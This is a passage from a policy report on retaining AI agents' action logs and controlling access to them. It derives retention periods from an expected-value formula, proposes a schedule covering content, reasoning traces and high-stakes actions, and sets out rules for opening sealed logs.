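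*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that comes closer to providing the evidence needed in a dispute. It records the action the agent proposed, the exact command that ran, its effect, and the approval prompt that a person saw. The record of that prompt would clear the support worker. The prototype leaves out reasoning traces because they vary between models and raise privacy and trade-secrecy concerns, and because a model's provider may forbid customers to log them.

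The proposals agree that an organisation should start with a detailed record, and most would give different readers access to different parts of it. They differ most over reasoning traces. To choose a retention period, an organisation also needs some idea of how quickly a record loses its value.

### Calculating a retention period

Suppose someone will need a certain record with probability *p*, and having it is then worth *v*, counting the benefit to the person harmed as well as to the company. Each month of storage costs *c*, mostly through the risk that a thief, a curious employee or a future owner will read the record. *F*(*T*) is the share of needs that arise within *T* months. Keeping the record for *T* months has an expected net value of

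*p* · *v* · *F*(*T*) − *c* · *T*

The company should erase the record when another month would cost more than it is likely to bring. If *f* is the density of *F*, meaning the rate at which needs arise at a given age, this happens when

*p* · *v* · *f*(*T*) = *c*

A simple assumption is that the lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* months, so that most needs arise early and the rate falls steadily. The best period is then

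*T* = *m* · ln(*p* · *v* / (*m* · *c*))

European police requests for call records suggest a rough value for *m* of 2.5 months. With that mean, 70 per cent of needs would arise within three months and 91 per cent within six. These percentages are close to the European Commission's rounded figures, though its exact figures fit a mean of about three months slightly better.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one run in 10,000 leads to a dispute, that the log is then worth $10,000, and that the risk of storing it costs one cent a month. The log's expected value is $1, or 100 times the monthly cost. The formula gives 2.5 × ln(40), or about nine months. The first month of storage is worth 33 cents, the ninth is worth 1.3 cents, and the tenth is worth 0.9 cents, less than it costs. With a mean lag of three months instead of 2.5, the answer would be ten and a half months.

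Because of the logarithm, the inputs can be quite rough. Stakes ten times higher lengthen the period by only about six months, and a risk ten times higher shortens it by the same amount. An error of a factor of two in either changes the period by less than two months. If the expected value is less than 2.5 times the monthly cost, the company shouldn't store the record at all.

The answer is much more sensitive to late discoveries. Suppose that 90 per cent of needs follow the pattern above and the other 10 per cent have a mean lag of two years (also invented). About 7 per cent of all needs would then arise after the first year, which is between the 2 per cent in the nine-country police data and the 10 per cent in Poland.

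| Expected value divided by monthly cost | Best period with a mean lag of 2.5 months | Best period with some late discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 months | 1.0 month |
| 10 | 3.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 100 | 9.2 months | 9.8 months |
| 1,000 | 15 months | 34 months |

Late discoveries barely change how long most records should be kept, but they more than double the retention period for records that are very valuable and carry little risk. It therefore makes sense to keep a small part of the log for years and most of it for weeks, rather than everything for a period in between.

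The formula alone can't set the retention period. Nobody has published the distribution of lags for customers' agents, and police requests are a poor substitute because detectives look for records, while most victims of an agent's mistake don't know that any records exist. Some of Anthropic's incidents took more than six months to discover, so the tail may be longer than the police data show. A company that does the calculation itself may also count its own legal costs and ignore the victim's loss, which would make *v* too small and the period too short. Regulators or industry bodies should therefore set the defaults.

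### The proposed schedule

The schedule below is this report's proposal, not a published standard or a summary of the law. The periods come from the formula where it applies and otherwise from the cases in earlier sections.

| Record | Period | Who may read it | What triggers a hold | Sealing and erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine content: prompts, emails, search results and replies from runs with no high-stakes action | 30 days | The user; engineers working on a reported fault | A complaint or suspected fault involving that run | Erase after 30 days |
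| Reasoning traces | As long as the content of the same run | Investigators | The same events as for the content | Seal from the first day; erase with the content |
| Action metadata: time, tool, target, reference number, result, agent version and approver | One year | The user; an affected person, for their own entry; complaints staff, by reference number | A complaint about the action | Seal the link to names from the first day; erase everything but totals after a year |
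| High-stakes actions | One year for the full run; three years for the action's entry | Investigators, with a second party's approval; an affected person, for their own entry | A complaint, a query from another organisation or an automatic alert | Seal from the first day; erase each part on its own date |
| Confirmed incidents | Until the company has put the harm right and the known victims' time to sue has run out | Investigators and regulators; victims, for the part about them | Confirmation starts the hold | Seal when the case closes; later erase all but an account of the cause without names |
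| Internal tests | Two years | Safety staff and outside evaluators | Any sign that the test reached a real system | Erase after two years; erase real people's data sooner if no victim or investigator needs it |

Each retention period should start when the action takes effect, not when the agent writes the entry. If an agent books a flight eleven months ahead, a one-year period that starts at booking would leave only a month after departure to discover a mistake.

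Routine content has the shortest retention period because it is the most private part of the log and seldom matters to a dispute. If an agent only summarised some emails, for example, the user can usually see a mistake at once. An expected value of about four times the monthly cost gives a retention period of roughly a month, which several AI companies already allow. Some faults will surface later, and engineers will have to reproduce them instead of reading about them in the log.

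Reasoning traces should be kept exactly as long as the content they refer to, such as emails. If the emails are deleted first, an investigator can't check whether the model described them correctly and may be misled by the trace. Deleting the trace first would make it harder to study why the model acted as it did. Managers should not be able to read traces to judge staff, because a trace may contain a model's mistaken remarks about the people it was working with.

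Action metadata reveals much less than a transcript, and it is the first thing needed to investigate most complaints. The table with late discoveries gives just under ten months for a ratio of 100, so a year leaves some margin. Unlike in Sharif's format, each entry should include the booking reference in readable form, but it should leave out the text of any message. The company should store names separately, linked by a different random number for each action.

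An action is high-stakes if it is hard to reverse and affects someone's health, money, job, legal position, safety or accounts. So is anything an agent does in the name of someone other than its user. The full run is both more valuable and more dangerous than an ordinary action entry, so the ratio may again be about 100, and keeping the run for a year seems reasonable. The action entry alone carries little risk and could decide a serious claim, so a ratio of 1,000 is used, which gives 34 months, rounded up to three years in the schedule.

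The company should label actions as high-stakes based on the tool the agent used, not on a model's judgment of the conversation. Any use of a tool that cancels medical appointments is high-stakes, whatever the emails contain. If the label is missing, the software should treat the run as high-stakes and seal it, in case the labelling has failed as it did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Confirmed incidents need no estimate of *p*, because someone already needs the record. The company should tell the victims promptly. This is right in itself, and it starts the time limit on many legal claims, so the company can close the file sooner. An error mark against a support worker or an agent should expire separately, and usually sooner, even if investigators still need the file.

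Internal tests carry little privacy risk, and keeping their logs for two years would give investigators more than a year to work after the end of an eleven-month fault like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The company should keep the test environment and a working copy of the model for just as long. Contractors' open-ended conversations are more like customers' chats, so the company should restrict them similarly.

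The table omits system prompts, scaffolding code and records of model changes because they belong to the product rather than to a run. Like a broker's compliance manuals, they should stay on file while they are in use and for at least three years afterwards.

The law may require a different period. Every run of an agent that the EU classes as high-risk should count as high-stakes, so that its log is kept well beyond the six-month minimum. California's requirement to keep employment records for four years would override the schedule, but the employer could seal the records for most of that time. Where a short deadline for claims means the records are needed for less time, as with rejected job applicants in Germany, the employer should erase them sooner.

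### Rules for opening a log

Sealing the logs from the first day is the most important part of the schedule for preventing stigma, because research on criminal records suggests that closing a record late does little to repair the early damage. Sealing works only if the company has clear rules for unsealing the logs.

The company should publish a short list of permitted reasons for opening a log: fixing a fault, answering a complaint, investigating suspected harm or abuse, and obeying a valid legal demand. No one could use a log for setting premiums, advertising or ranking employees, and using one to train a model would require the separate consent of everyone whose words are in it. Strict limits on use make longer recordings easier to accept, as with cockpit recordings.

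A second party should approve each request to read sealed records. At the insurer, an engineer might ask the data protection officer, who doesn't report to the engineer's manager. The request should name the run, the purpose and the smallest part of the log that would serve that purpose. If the insurer is under suspicion, an outsider should approve both requests and refusals, since a company can hide its mistakes by keeping a log closed.

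Searching an archive with a model should count as reading it, even if no employee sees the text. For a search across many customers' logs, the approver should see the question given to the model, the number of runs the search covers and the rule for passing a result to a person. The company should try the search on a small sample and count the false alarms before widening it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues show how to enforce a narrow request by encrypting each event with its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets only those three keys and can't work out the others. They concede that this works only when the disclosure is cooperative. The system derives the keys for a batch of events from one batch key, and a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch. A company that wants to erase single events by destroying their keys should generate each key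 at random instead, because it could recreate a derived key from the batch key.

Each time someone opens an agent's logs, a separate access log should record the reader's name, the time, the purpose, the approver and the records opened. Birkholz and colleagues likewise call for an audit of log access when authorities see an agent's records. Readers must not be able to edit the access log. Ren and colleagues treat any record that an agent can rewrite as the agent's own report, and an access log that its readers could rewrite calls for the same caution. The access log should also include failed requests for records that no longer exist, as Lithuania's statistics did.

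A person affected by an action should get a copy of the entry about it without having to sue or explain why they want it. If the copy followed Shi and DiFranzo's list for third parties, it would tell the brother that the insurer's agent cancelled his appointment while acting for another person, and how to have this corrected. He would not see his sister's other emails. To keep strangers from getting information this way, the insurer could ask for the booking reference and send the copy only to the contact details on the booking.

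He can't ask for an entry he doesn't know about, so the agent should announce itself when it acts. The cancellation could include a note for the clinic to forward to the patient, saying that an automated agent made the request and giving a reference number. The brother might then have found out on 26 March and rebooked that afternoon. Such notices would also let logs be deleted sooner. If they cut the mean lag from 2.5 months to one, the best retention period in the example would fall from about nine months to less than five.

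Legal holds should cover only the runs in dispute. If a litigant needs to know how often something happens, as the publishers suing OpenAI did, a random sample may be enough. Each hold should have an owner and be reviewed regularly, perhaps every six months, and normal deletion should resume as soon as the hold ends. Otherwise, a company that is often sued would gradually stop deleting anything. Only people who need a held record for the case should have access to it.

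The company needs a plan for insolvency while it can still afford one. Its privacy policy should state that logs are not for sale and may be transferred only to a successor that runs the same service under the same limits. The dispute over Character.AI's chats depended partly on such wording. If no successor takes over the service, an independent custodian should hold the sealed high-stakes records until their retention periods end, using money the company has set aside. The company should delete all other records immediately, except those on hold. A court might still override the plan, which is another reason not to keep old transcripts longer than necessary.

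### Objections

Storage, at least, is cheap, though some companies will say they can't afford this schedule. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an overhead of 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per event, and a cost of $2.30 to deposit proofs for 100,000 events on a public blockchain. If the insurer's agent handles 10,000 bookings a year with 50 events each (an invented figure), the overhead comes to 256 megabytes and the proofs cost $11.50. The tests used mostly synthetic workloads, and full transcripts take up more space, but the totals would have to rise enormously to become a significant expense for an insurer.

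Staff time is the larger expense, because people have to approve requests, remove other people's details and answer complaints. Well-organised logs can reduce the time needed. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for events in which a safety rule had been applied, a query on structured fields returned only relevant results, while only about 1 in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant. An employee using the text search would waste hours and read a lot of private material unnecessarily.

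Small deployers have a better case. A dentist with two employees can't appoint an independent approver, and may not know where the booking agent's logs are. The software supplier should therefore build the schedule into the product and switch it on by default. A professional association could approve requests for its members. However, one supplier would hold the logs of thousands of practices, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Keeping the decryption keys with each practice would limit the damage from a theft, but a practice that lost its keys could no longer read its logs.

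Customers with zero data retention contracts can follow the schedule without defeating the purpose of those contracts, because the contracts concern what the provider stores, and the deployer can keep the log itself. A hospital may have excellent reasons to keep patients' words away from an AI company, but those reasons don't justify having no record of what its agent did to a patient. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who qualifies for such contracts, mainly to reduce misuse. A provider could also require any customer whose agent takes high-stakes actions to keep at least the action entries. These customers could then report the number of confirmed errors for each model version, so that the provider would notice a fault that each of them sees only once every few years.

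The schedule will sometimes fail victims who discover the harm late. Under the assumptions about late discovery above, about 7 per cent of needs for the records would arise after the full run had been deleted, and about 2 per cent after the three-year entry had been deleted. These victims may be among the most badly hurt, such as a patient whose tumour grows unnoticed for years. Putting a copy of the entry in the patient's medical file would be better than keeping every transcript for a decade, since clinics already protect such files and usually keep them for many years. Courts could also require less proof from a claimant whose evidence a company erased, especially if the company had never told the claimant about the agent's action.

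Some privacy advocates would prefer companies to store nothing by default. They can argue that any archive attracts thieves, litigants and buyers, that companies tend to weaken their promises about access when they need money, and that people are less candid when they think someone is keeping a record. The cases of ChatGPT and Character.AI are good evidence for the first two points. The advocates may well be right about routine content. The schedule keeps it only briefly because the benefits of keeping it only slightly outweigh the harms, and a company that can find faults and abuse without it should not store it at all. In any case, users should be able to switch off storage for runs that have no outside effect.

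The argument is much weaker for actions that affect other people. If the patient chose to keep no record of the cancellation, she would be giving up her brother's evidence as well as her own. If the log were stored only on her device, he would need her to share it, and some victims will be in conflict with the user whose agent harmed them. For example, an abusive husband could use an agent to close his wife's bank account and then delete the log. The company should therefore keep the entry for any action that affects someone else, even when the user has asked it to store nothing.
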